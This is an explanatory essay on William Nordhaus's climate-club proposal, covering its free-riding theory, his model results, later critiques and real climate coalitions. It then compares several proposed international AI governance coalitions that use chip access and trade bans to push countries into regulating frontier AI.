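# Nordhaus's climate clubs as a template for AI governance coalitions

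## What is a climate club, and why did Nordhaus think it would work?

A climate club is a group of countries that agree to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and put a tariff on goods from countries outside the group. The best-known version comes from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2018 and died on 30 October 2026. *Remembering William Nordhaus, with Robert Stavins*, a Resources for the Future podcast episode from the month after his death, presents the clubs as one part of a legacy better known for DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) argued that climate treaties fail because countries can stay out of them without penalty, and that a modest tariff would change this. Writers on AI governance have since proposed similarly structured coalitions of states, not all of them citing Nordhaus.

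Nordhaus was thinking mainly of the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. High-income countries agreed to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to 5 percent below the 1990 level, and they could trade emission permits among themselves. The protocol had no penalty for staying out. The United States withdrew in 2001, Canada also left, and no middle-income or developing country signed up to replace them. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, a version of the argument for general readers published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nordhaus put the protocol's coverage at 63 percent of 1990 world emissions as first designed and barely one-fifth of world emissions by 2012, when it ended. The Paris accord of 2015 lets each country set its own target. As Nordhaus (2020) pointed out in *The Climate Club*, it also has no penalty for missing the target or leaving.

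### Why countries do so little on their own

A stable climate is a global public good because every country benefits from it, whether or not it helped provide it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. This gives countries a reason to free-ride, or benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A government can tax or regulate free-riders within its own country, but no authority can do the same to countries, because international law binds a state only to what it has accepted. In a simple example from Nordhaus, a country can spend $100 on cutting emissions and prevent $200 of damage worldwide, but only $20 of that damage would have fallen on the country itself. The world would gain $100 overall, but the country would lose $80, so it does not spend the money.

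The 2015 paper turns this into a formula. A country's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on cutting emissions, minus the climate damage it suffers. Countries differ only in size. The cost of cutting rises with the square of the fraction of emissions cut, and damage rises in proportion to world emissions. Write γ for the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, and θᵢ for country i's share of world output. When country i emits one ton less, the world saves γ, but the country itself saves only θᵢγ. It therefore goes on cutting until the next ton would cost more than that, which is the same as charging a carbon price of

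pᵢ = θᵢ × γ

If γ is $25, a country with a fifth of world output stops at $5. The world average, with each country weighted by its size, is

Σ θᵢ × (θᵢγ) = γ × Σ θᵢ²

The efficient price, which counts the damage to every country, is γ. So the noncooperative outcome, in which each country acts only in its own interest, reaches a fraction of the efficient price equal to the sum of the squared shares. For ten equal countries, that fraction is 10 × 0.1², or 10 percent. With the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus gets about 12 percent. His more detailed RICE-2010 model, with 12 regions and many periods, gives 11 percent, so the simplifications seem to have little effect on this particular number.

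### Why treaties without penalties stay small

Two countries will usually gain by negotiating. If both set their carbon price at the sum of the pair's own damages, each pays somewhat more and benefits from the other's extra cuts. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might have been a coalition of this kind. Larger coalitions are harder to sustain because each new member raises the carbon price that is best for the group as a whole, and with it the amount that any one member would save by leaving.

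Suppose all countries are identical. Let one unit be the amount a country cuts when it acts alone, and let each unit cut by any country be worth 1 to every country. Cutting *a* units then costs *a*²/2. In a coalition of *m* countries, each member cuts *m* units. A member that leaves goes back to cutting 1 unit and saves (*m*² − 1)/2. But it loses the benefit of *m* − 1 units of its own cuts, and the remaining *m* − 1 countries each cut one unit less, so its total loss is 2(*m* − 1). In a coalition of two, leaving saves 1.5 and loses 2, so both stay. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 4. With four, leaving saves 7.5 and loses only 6, so a member gains by leaving.

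Nordhaus therefore finds that only coalitions of two or three countries are stable, however many countries there are and however high the social cost of carbon. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the world carbon price would be twice the noncooperative price, or a fifth of the efficient one. In a 1739 passage reprinted in Issues in Science and Technology, David Hume similarly argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

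Because countries deal with one another year after year, members might try to hold a larger group together with threats. But inside the climate game, a member can only threaten to withhold its own emission cuts, which would harm itself along with everyone else. The most drastic threat, to dissolve the whole treaty after one violation, is hard to believe when the violator is a small emitter. Nordhaus calls these penalties internal. An external penalty works through a different relationship, such as trade. His example is a whaling treaty whose parties put a duty on related products from a country that refuses to cooperate. The economist Scott Barrett had reviewed the existing environmental treaties and found that very few of those for global public goods got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. The ones that succeeded included external penalties.

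### The design of the club

Economists had studied clubs since the 1960s, and Nordhaus took from their work four conditions for a successful club. The members must have something like a public good to share. Each member must be better off, even after counting its dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without losing much themselves. The membership must be stable, with no member wanting to leave. A military alliance can meet all four conditions, and so can the world trading system, where the dues are a country's own low tariffs and the benefit is access to other countries' markets.

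An ordinary climate treaty fails the third condition, since nobody can shut a country out of a stable climate. Nordhaus proposed adding a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, tariff-free access to their markets. Each member must keep its domestic carbon price at or above a minimum, such as $25 a ton, through a tax, a permit market or both. Members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders, whatever their carbon content. If an outsider sells $100 billion of goods to the club, a 5 percent tariff comes to $5 billion. Nordhaus would have exempted the poorest countries until they reached middle income.

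He also needed members to be willing to carry out the threat. Sanctions usually cost the sender money; European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for instance, are likely to raise energy prices in Europe. A small tariff, however, can benefit a large importing country. When the country taxes imports, it buys less of them, and foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. The country then pays foreign sellers less for what it still buys, and its treasury collects the duty. Its consumers lose from higher prices at home, but at low rates the gain is larger. This gain comes at the expense of countries outside the club and depends on their not retaliating with tariffs of their own.

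Most earlier proposals for climate tariffs favoured a carbon border tax, a duty proportional to the carbon emitted in making the imported goods. Nordhaus thought this was complicated and weak. Much carbon dioxide comes from producing things that countries do not trade. Coal-fired power stations, for example, were a major source of American emissions, yet the United States exported less than 1 percent of its electricity. A border tax protects domestic industry against competitors who pay no carbon price, and it reduces the shift of production abroad. The uniform tariff, by contrast, is meant to get countries to join the club. Nordhaus justified taxing all goods on the grounds that a country outside the club harms others through all its emissions, not just those from making traded goods.

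Nordhaus prefers one carbon price to national emission quotas partly because equal prices lead every country to make the cheapest cuts first. He also argues, following the economist Martin Weitzman, that countries can bargain over a single number, whereas with quotas each wants a loose limit for itself and tight limits for the others. Quotas also divide a fixed total, and any such division can be overturned. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the split, two of them can propose 110, 110 and 80, and the next majority can overturn that split too. Nordhaus left side payments between members out of the design for the same reason.

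Countries would still disagree about the carbon price. In one calculation, with a social cost of carbon of $25 and a 5 percent tariff, a region's preferred price ranges from $9 for South Africa and $14 for China to $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. Nordhaus did not try to predict what price countries would agree on, but he found that every region would prefer a club with a modest price to no club.

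### What the model showed

To see whether actual countries would join, Nordhaus built C-DICE, a coalition version of his climate model. It covers a single period, centred on 2011, and 15 regions, which are either single countries or groups such as Latin America. Each region has its own output, emissions, trade with the others and costs of cutting emissions, and it bears a share of world climate damage in proportion to its GDP. Estimates of the gains and losses from tariffs come from a separate trade model. Nordhaus ran all 44 combinations of four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) and 11 tariffs (0 to 10 percent). He always set the required carbon price equal to the social cost of carbon. The $100 runs therefore have a more demanding club than the $25 runs, and also assume that carbon does four times as much harm.

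For each combination, he looked for a stable coalition, one whose membership no country or group of countries would gain by changing. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 clubs, and checking each against every other would take about a billion comparisons, so he used a shortcut. The program starts with some membership, picks a group of regions at random, and switches the members in that group to non-members and the non-members to members. If the switch benefits every region in the group, the new membership replaces the old one. The program repeats this until no switch succeeds or the memberships begin to recur.

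Nordhaus works through the United States' decision on whether to join a club with a carbon price of $25 when all the other high-income countries are already members. The amounts are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| US choice | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Trade effect | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
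| Stay out, 4 percent tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| Join, 4 percent tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

Without a tariff, joining the club costs the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and prevents only $3.4 billion in damage to the country, leaving it $8.2 billion worse off. With the tariff, the United States loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out, and gains $36.7 billion if it joins and taxes imports from countries that have not. Joining then leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

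The $36.7 billion comes from taxing outsiders, so much of it is temporary. It shrinks as outsiders join, and a club of every country would have no one left to tax. Countries would stay in a full club because they feared being the only one outside it. Nordhaus estimates that with a tariff of just 2 percent and all other regions in the club, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion a year in trade. That is somewhat more than the $8.2 billion it would save, and fairly close to the $16 billion of damage it would inflict on other countries. Over all 15 regions, the corresponding penalties add up to $102 billion and the damage to $124 billion, so a 2 percent tariff works roughly like a tax on the harm.

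No region joins at a zero tariff, whatever the carbon price. Beyond that, the outcome depends heavily on how much the club asks.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff that brings in all or nearly all regions | Cut in world emissions if all join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 2–3 percent | 9 percent |
| $25 | 2–3 percent | 18 percent |
| $50 | about 5 percent | 36 percent |
| $100 | none up to 10 percent | 72 percent |

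The first two rows show a range because the paper gives 3 percent in its results and 2 percent in its conclusion. Of the 44 combinations, 38 had a stable coalition. The other six cycled among several small or medium-sized ones. At a price of $50 and a tariff of 2 percent, for example, the club averaged 2.9 members. Where the club worked, the losses from distorted trade were tiny. At a price of $50 and a tariff of 6 percent, two regions stayed out, and the world gained $228 billion a year, compared with $0.7 billion in trade losses. Canada joined in 88 percent of the cases with a tariff and the European Union in 83 percent, but India joined in only 53 percent and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45 percent.

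The club's failure at a $100 carbon price is the most important result for anyone who wants to copy the design. A large country that bears a tenth of world damage would set a carbon price of $2.50 on its own when the social cost of carbon is $25, and $10 when it is $100. To join the club, it would have to go from $2.50 to $25 in the first case and from $10 to $100 in the second. In the model, doubling the price doubles the emission cut, so the cost of cutting emissions roughly quadruples, while an outsider loses the same amount to the tariff as before. At some point paying the tariff costs less than membership. The club then shrinks quickly, because a tariff that only a few countries levy does outsiders little harm. At middling tariffs, the average world carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Bourany (2024), in a later model of the same design, likewise finds that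 a wider membership requires a lower carbon tax.

These thresholds are approximate. When Nordhaus varied his estimate of emissions-reduction costs by a factor of three, the results at $50 and $100 changed considerably. Changing the regional distribution of climate damage made almost no difference. He later wrote that such models offer "insights rather than single-digit accuracy".

Nordhaus also used the model to test the Kyoto Protocol. He started with the countries that had binding limits under the protocol, set the tariff at zero, and let the program search for a stable coalition. Every run collapsed to the noncooperative outcome, and Nordhaus concluded that the protocol "was doomed from the start". The result matches what happened to Kyoto, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model's assumptions largely determined it. A member of the model's club has to charge the full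 carbon price, and the others do not lower theirs when it leaves, so with no tariff a country that leaves loses only the small benefit of its own cuts. In the simple theory, pairs of countries can still cooperate because they choose a price that suits them both, but the model does not allow that choice.

### What the argument takes for granted

In the model, outsiders do not retaliate against the tariff. Nordhaus knew that a duty on all goods from non-members would conflict with existing trade law, and he thought it unwise to look for exceptions that might allow it. He instead proposed amending the law to permit the tariff within a climate treaty and forbid retaliation. He wanted this partly to mark climate change as an especially grave threat and to discourage governments from using such tariffs for "every worthy initiative".

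Nordhaus also assumed that countries ratify what they negotiate and then do what they promised. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* draws on earlier work that separates the problems of getting countries to join, keeping them in, and making them comply. The 2015 model deals with the first two. In his 2020 article, Nordhaus extended the penalty to members that miss their obligations, which assumes that other members can tell when this happens. He also assumed that governments pursue their country's economic interest, without allowing for ideology or short-sightedness, and he left out the possibility of a catastrophic threshold in climate damage.

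Nordhaus called the club an idealised blueprint and the 2015 results an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal. His strongest reservation was that using trade as a weapon would put at risk the open trading system, which took decades to negotiate and has, in his view, raised living standards around the world. He wanted countries to adopt such a regime only if the benefits for the climate were clear and worth that risk.

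## Has the climate club survived criticism and practice?

Critics objected within months to Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders would not retaliate. According to The Harvard Crimson (2015), Richard Zeckhauser of the Harvard Kennedy School told a panel with Nordhaus that "not so nice" countries could easily retaliate and that tariffs tend to get out of hand. Economists have since added retaliation to their models and found that the club can survive it, though how well the club does depends heavily on its founding members.

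### Retaliation and the choice of founders

A small club has little leverage because its members buy only a small part of an outsider's exports, so their tariffs cost the outsider little. The members sell mostly to outsiders, so a counter-tariff can hurt them badly. Hagen and Schneider found in *Trade Sanctions and the Stability of Climate Coalitions* (2021) that sanctions hold a coalition together and draw others in only above a certain size, below which retaliation outweighs the sanctions and makes membership less attractive. Europe and the United States both have to be members for this to work. Even when sanctions enlarge the club, they can distort trade enough to cause substantial losses, whereas the losses in Nordhaus's model are tiny.

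Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, reach a more hopeful result with a more detailed trade model of 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. A group of founders moves first. Every member raises its carbon tax to a common target, trades freely with other members, and sets the taxes on trade with outsiders that serve it best. Outsiders retaliate in the same way but otherwise keep their existing policies. Each remaining country then weighs the cost of the carbon tax against the cost of the trade penalties. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour look for the highest carbon tax at which every country joins, so that the penalties never have to be imposed.

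| Founders | Highest carbon tax with every country in, per ton | Cut in world emissions | Share of the achievable cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4 percent | 33 percent |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6 percent | 45 percent |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0 percent | 68 percent |

The achievable cut is 41 percent, which a worldwide carbon tax equal to the full social cost of carbon (here $156 a ton) would deliver.

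The choice of founders matters because countries join in sequence. When the EU and the United States start a club with a $53 carbon tax, Canada, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Once they are in, staying out costs the next group more. China joins late, and Australia and India join last. Founders with larger markets can set a higher carbon tax before it deters other countries from joining.

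Part of the gain from adding China, however, comes from the model's assumption that founders keep to the rules. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that each founder ends up better off than it is today, but not whether it would do better still by leaving. Making China a founder therefore means the club no longer has to persuade the world's largest emitter. The penalties are also much harsher than Nordhaus's. A country's optimal import and export taxes come to about 17 percent for the median product, whereas Nordhaus could fill a club with tariffs of 2 to 5 percent. So the result addresses the retaliation objection only for founders that are large, committed and willing to threaten a trade war.

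### How much a club can ask of its members

Even with the three largest economies as founders, the highest workable carbon tax is 57 percent of the social cost of carbon. With only the EU and the United States as founders, it is about a third. If the club sets a higher tax, countries drop out, as they did in Nordhaus's own model at $100 a ton.

*Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus 2021) returned to this limit with a model that covers many periods instead of one. Nordhaus used it to look for "supportable policies", which countries would have an incentive to follow. He found that neither a club nor rapid technological change could meet the goals of international climate policy alone. Deep cuts are so expensive without rapid technological change that the sanctions needed to induce them would cost too much, and countries go on free-riding without a club even when clean technology improves quickly.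 The two together can meet the goals, an interaction Nordhaus called the major surprise of the study. This fits his 2015 reasoning, since cheaper emission cuts lower the cost of membership while the penalty for staying out remains. A club that fails at a high carbon price today might therefore succeed at the same price later.

In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) keeps the tariff threat but requires less of most countries. A small first tier of countries chooses its own carbon price. Every other country must charge at least a fixed fraction, called the match rate, of the first tier's average price or face tariffs. This gives the first tier more reason to cut emissions, because each ton it cuts brings further cuts elsewhere.

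If countries differ only in size, the effect is easy to calculate. Write φ for the first tier's share of the world economy and α for the match rate. The first tier, acting together, then sets its carbon price at this fraction of the efficient one:

φ + α(1 − φ)

The EU and the United States bear about 22 percent of world climate damage in Iverson's data. Without matching, they would choose a carbon price equal to 22 percent of the efficient price. A match rate of 42 percent raises this to 0.22 + 0.42 × 0.78, or 55 percent. The full model gives 60 percent, mainly because the two economies emit less carbon per dollar of output than the rest of the world.

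When every country acts alone, the world makes 7 percent of the efficient emission cuts. An ordinary EU–US club that nobody else joins raises this to 9 percent, and the two-tier club raises it to about a third. The paper's conclusion still gives over 50 percent, which appears to predate Iverson's correction of an error in how he measured GDP. Matching also saves money, because many of the cheapest cuts are outside the first tier. If a coalition with 22 percent of world emissions makes all the cuts itself, it pays 11.3 times the efficient cost. If the rest of the world matches 10 percent of the coalition's carbon price, this falls to 2.5 times.

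Iverson does not model a trade war. He assumes that the first tier can demand a match rate equal to its share of world GDP without provoking one, and he concedes that this rule is ad hoc. He also calculates the tariffs that the club would have to threaten. They seem modest for Britain and Canada, at well below 1 percent, and for Australia and Brazil, at close to 5 percent. Founders are harder to hold to the full bargain, and the EU would have to threaten the United States with a tariff of more than 7 percent. If the two do not threaten each other, the world makes only 16 percent of the efficient cuts. Iverson also finds that China would gain almost $70 billion a year in the second tier but lose $10 billion in the first. His design differs from Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's, but his result for China is a reason to doubt that it would volunteer as a founder in theirs.

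### The conflict with trade law

A climate club withholds market access from outsiders, but governments have already promised one another this access. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require a member to give all other members the lowest tariff it gives any of them. A tariff on countries that stay out of a climate club breaks this rule unless an exception covers it.

Nordhaus wanted to amend the WTO's rules. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), reply that the WTO has passed only two amendments and that these took about twenty years to become law. They propose a club that could start under the existing rules. Members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with interim goals every five years. They would put high tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive products traded with outsiders, and a uniform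 surcharge of at most 10 percent on other imports, except for listed environmentally useful goods. Members that missed their interim goals would also face rising tariffs.

The legal case rests mainly on an exception in the WTO's rules for measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources", which a country may use if it also takes such measures at home. Mavroidis and Tarr rely on three lines of rulings:

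- In a dispute between Indonesia and the EU over palm oil, a WTO panel accepted that limiting greenhouse gas emissions counts as conservation of this kind.
- Several rulings allow a country to discriminate between trading partners if the discrimination has a rational relation to the aim of the policy.
- In a dispute over American shrimp imports, the WTO required the United States to admit goods from countries that reached the same environmental goal by other means.

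Because of the shrimp ruling, the proposed club lets each member choose its own policies, whereas Nordhaus required a carbon price. Mavroidis and Tarr think this is better policy anyway. A Nordhaus club would penalise Bhutan, for example, which has net-zero emissions but no carbon price. But the change brings back the national emission targets that Nordhaus wanted to avoid.

Mavroidis and Tarr admit that their club raises unsettled legal questions, though they expect a panel to uphold it. The uniform surcharge, the part closest to Nordhaus's design, looks hardest to defend because it falls even on goods with almost no carbon in them. A favourable ruling would not remove the political risk, and they acknowledge that the club may need the United States to join or at least refrain from countermeasures.

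### Whether rich countries may coerce poor ones

A club of large economies would in effect write rules for countries that had no part in the negotiations but depend on selling to its members. Unger reviewed 136 publications in *Climate Club Politics* (2026) and found that only about 10 percent mention justice or equity. Iverson responds to the charge of "neocolonial bullying" by arguing that the climate problem cannot be solved without some coercion, that the most powerful economies are best placed to apply it, and that second-tier countries gain the most from his club. If his model is right, poorer countries would be better off than with no agreement, but they would still have no say in the terms.

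The usual concession is to ask less of poor countries, as Nordhaus did by exempting the poorest. Mavroidis and Tarr would give developing countries with low emissions until 2055 to reach net zero, and rich members would contribute to a fund for poorer ones. But they offer the largest emitters neither a later deadline nor lower tariffs. India, which has high total emissions but low emissions per person, could probably draw on the fund but would face the full penalty for staying out. Exempting India would reduce the club's effect on emissions. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, the club achieves its largest emissions cuts only if big developing countries such as India and Indonesia join, and they are nearly indifferent about joining.

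Nordhaus's design has no voluntary payments between countries, but such payments might partly replace penalties. Dutta and Mateen (2025) find in a theoretical model that a club without them has at most three members. If members can pay non-members, the club grows to half of all countries, and if non-members can pay as well, there is an equilibrium in which every country joins.

### What governments have actually built

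No government has yet tried the club that these models describe. Unger found no climate club with binding rules and sanctions like Nordhaus's, and none that levies a tariff or carbon border tax. Most of the publications Unger reviewed analyse hypothetical clubs. Existing clubs mainly share knowledge, give technical help and draw attention to neglected problems, and their commitments are often shallow. Most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, for instance, either used no coal when they joined or were already well into phasing it out. Under the Global Methane Pledge, 160 countries agreed to a collective 30 percent cut in methane emissions by 2030, but four years later only a few had concrete plans.

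In 2022 the G7 launched a Climate Club on Germany's initiative. It shares the name of Nordhaus's proposal but does not test it, because countries face no penalty for staying out. It began with the G7 countries and grew to 46 members after Germany set out to recruit countries in the Global South. In Nordhaus's model, a club grows because members penalize countries that stay out, whereas this one could grow because joining requires so little.

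The EU and the United States came closer to a Nordhaus club between 2021 and 2024, when they negotiated a common arrangement for steel and aluminium. The rules under discussion would have taxed all steel imports with emissions above a threshold. According to Unger, the United States wanted to exclude China, while the EU may have hoped to push China into making cleaner steel. A Nordhaus club needs founders that want outsiders to join, and the two may not have agreed on this.

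In 2026 the EU began applying its carbon border tax, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to carbon-intensive imports. The tax is meant mainly to make importers face the same carbon price as European producers. EU institutions have also repeatedly described it as a way to get other countries to adopt equally strict climate policies. *How to Navigate the EU's CBAM Trilemma* calls this aim a "de facto climate club". Unger disagrees with the label and classes the tax as a domestic climate policy. The tax does give foreign governments some incentive to introduce a carbon price, because the EU deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin and they would keep the revenue. But that incentive is limited, since the tax covers only the carbon in certain goods sold to Europe.

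Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's estimates suggest that such taxes achieve little. If every country charged the border taxes that suited it best, world emissions would fall by a further 1.3 percent, or 3.4 percent of the additional cut that full cooperation could deliver. They give three reasons:

- The modelled tax uses the average emissions of a whole industry, so a single firm gains nothing by becoming cleaner.
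- Industries that trade little produce more than 80 percent of industrial emissions.
- Border taxes lower world demand for fossil fuels, and the resulting fall in price encourages countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to burn more.

The first reason may not apply to the EU's tax, which is based on individual producers' emissions where possible, but the other two do. In the same model, the EU could cut world emissions by at most around 5 percent on its own, including through its domestic carbon tax, compared with 13.4 percent if it founded a club. The EU's experience will therefore test the carbon border tax but provide little evidence about Nordhaus's uniform tariff.

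The best evidence for external penalties comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. *Earth Stewardship* attributes its success partly to the threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and likens this to Nordhaus's proposal. The protocol began with 46 countries and became the first environmental treaty in United Nations history that every country ratified. Since the ozone layer is also a global public good, the protocol is a test of Nordhaus's central idea, though not of his uniform tariff, because the restrictions applied only to ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. Joining also cost countries far less than giving up fossil fuels would, because the chemicals were a small part of the economy and industry found substitutes for them.

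## Which proposals for AI coalitions are built like a climate club?

At least four proposals for governing AI have the main parts of a climate club: a rule that members must follow, a benefit reserved for members, and a penalty for countries that stay out. They draw on nuclear treaties and on the regulation of aviation, shipping and finance, and none cites Nordhaus. Several newer coalitions look similar but lack one part. Some share chips or investment without requiring members to regulate AI, and the Paris Call of November 2026 calls for safety measures but has no penalties.

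Outsiders must also be able to escape the penalty by adopting the rule. Nordhaus's tariff ends once a country prices its carbon. A coalition that denied chips to a rival no matter what the rival did might slow it down, but would give it no reason to regulate its AI companies.

### Import bans that members must enforce

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would judge whether a country had adopted international safety standards and could enforce them. In one version, a certified country would license three things:

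- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer carries out in training;
- companies that train models using more than a set amount of compute;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed companies.

National regulators would inspect the companies, so that foreign officials would not learn the companies' technical secrets. Countries without such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would make it easier to join.

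Members would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. At first the import ban might be as narrow as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. But if most industries come to use AI, the ban could reach most of a country's exports, as Nordhaus's uniform tariff does. Customs officers would have to find out which AI systems a foreign supplier had used. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

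Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its government fails to meet international safety standards, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same international standards. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists those with weak ones. They report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This suggests that outside pressure can get governments to adopt rules, though Trager and colleagues note that it is much harder to tell whether the rules have reduced money laundering.

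An import ban raises no revenue and deprives the importing country of goods it wanted to buy, so each member would prefer to leave the banning to others, a problem that Nordhaus's tariff largely avoids. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the bans a condition of certification.

Suppose a member trades $5 billion a year in AI goods with uncertified countries and $50 billion with certified ones. If bans on trade with uncertified countries are voluntary, the member can keep both. If they are compulsory, a member that keeps the $5 billion in trade could lose its certificate, and with it the $50 billion. It therefore closes its market to uncertified countries too, which means the next country loses more trade by staying out. Members then enforce the bans by default, and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

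The process can also run in reverse. If a large market left, the remaining members would have more trade at stake outside the group and less inside it. Trager and colleagues warn that a few such departures could set off a cascade of others, and that even if the agreement survived, its bans would become voluntary again. The compulsory version would also take more political will to launch.

They are more optimistic than Nordhaus about trade law and think existing exceptions for safety and national security would probably cover their restrictions. A government might still have to show that its ban reduced the risk and that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

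Trager and colleagues describe "club approaches" as the closest in spirit to their own. In these, a group of aligned countries set standards among themselves, which would be quicker to start and make it easier to share sensitive information. Nordhaus's kind of club is different because it penalises outsiders. Trager and colleagues' proposal does too, so it resembles his kind of club more closely.

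### Chips as the benefit of membership

The other three designs rely mainly on advanced chips, which gives a small group of founders much more power than they would have in a climate club, where a few countries' tariffs do an outsider little harm. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the countries that control the supply of chips. These five could impose the full penalty from the start if they agreed. Outsiders could not rely on stockpiles for long, because each generation of chips is soon out of date.

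In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a coalition with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI to prevent global catastrophes, share the benefits of frontier AI with countries that would otherwise gain little, and stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The safety rules would cover only models with dangerous capabilities, and each member would decide how to regulate the rest. Governments would monitor large users of cloud computing to find companies that might be building dangerous models.

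The benefits might include subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe intends them partly to compensate members for the cost of regulation, much like the side payments that Nordhaus left out of his club. He warns that a country might take shared chips or models and then leave, so the benefits must be generous without encouraging members to leave.

Outsiders would have restricted access to chips, chipmaking equipment, large amounts of cloud computing and the most dangerous models. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe proposes detecting violations through expert inspections, members' reviews of one another and national intelligence. He expects governments to write the standards into their own laws because they are unlikely to let an international body regulate their AI industries directly.

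Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement makes a similar bargain more explicit. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether countries followed them, and participating countries would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to those that complied. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. The agreement would cover very few products, since fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips, according to an estimate Belfield cites.

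Belfield's argument centres on free-riding. Once some countries regulate frontier AI, another could attract business by becoming a "compute haven", like a tax haven. The regulating countries would then have both an economic and a security reason to withhold chips from it. Nordhaus similarly argues for penalising countries that leave emission cuts to others.

Belfield would build the agreement in four steps. Chipmakers and large buyers would first register each advanced chip. Auditors would then check who held the chips, and manufacturers would add features that could, for example, verify a chip's location. These three steps would mainly strengthen American export controls, which deny advanced chips to rivals without offering them a way to qualify. In the fourth step, countries would turn these controls into a club by making access to the chips depend on the agency's safeguards.

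### A club founded by rivals

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that would require far more of its members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades.

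Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been illegal. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

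Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this limit to match the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

In return, members could make, buy and use AI chips under supervision. Sales between members would normally go ahead, while sales to outsiders would face a "presumption of denial". Even members could buy chipmaking equipment only if the United States and China both agreed to each sale, because a country might join, build factories and then leave.

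Nordhaus found that higher dues require heavier penalties, and this draft has the heaviest penalties of the four. Members could use sanctions and visa bans against an outsider, and take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list as an incentive to join that members can own chips without facing such a response. Part of the benefit of membership is therefore safety from the other members, which makes the arrangement more coercive than a tariff.

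They expect governments to join mainly out of concern about the risk of extinction, once they understand it, rather than to avoid penalties. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. The incentives matter more for countries that remain unconvinced.

The draft by Scher and colleagues differs most from the other designs in its treatment of China, which it makes a founder with a veto. This removes the largest potential outsider, but the whole plan then depends on agreement between two rivals, the United States and China. Trager and colleagues want a worldwide system, though it might begin with a smaller group. O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies, but warns that his coalition would be much weaker without China if China develops its own chip industry. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely at first, and that China could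 get access to chips later if inspectors can verify compliance.

### Coalitions based on alliance or supply

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). Within countries, Amodei wants powerful models to be tested independently and governments to be able to block dangerous ones.

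If every member had to adopt this testing, the coalition would have dues much like those in O'Keefe's proposal. But Ryan describes no rule that a rival could adopt to gain entry. Universal participation is a longer-term aspiration, and until then only trusted partners get access. The restrictions might preserve the democracies' lead, but they would do little to change how a rival regulates AI.

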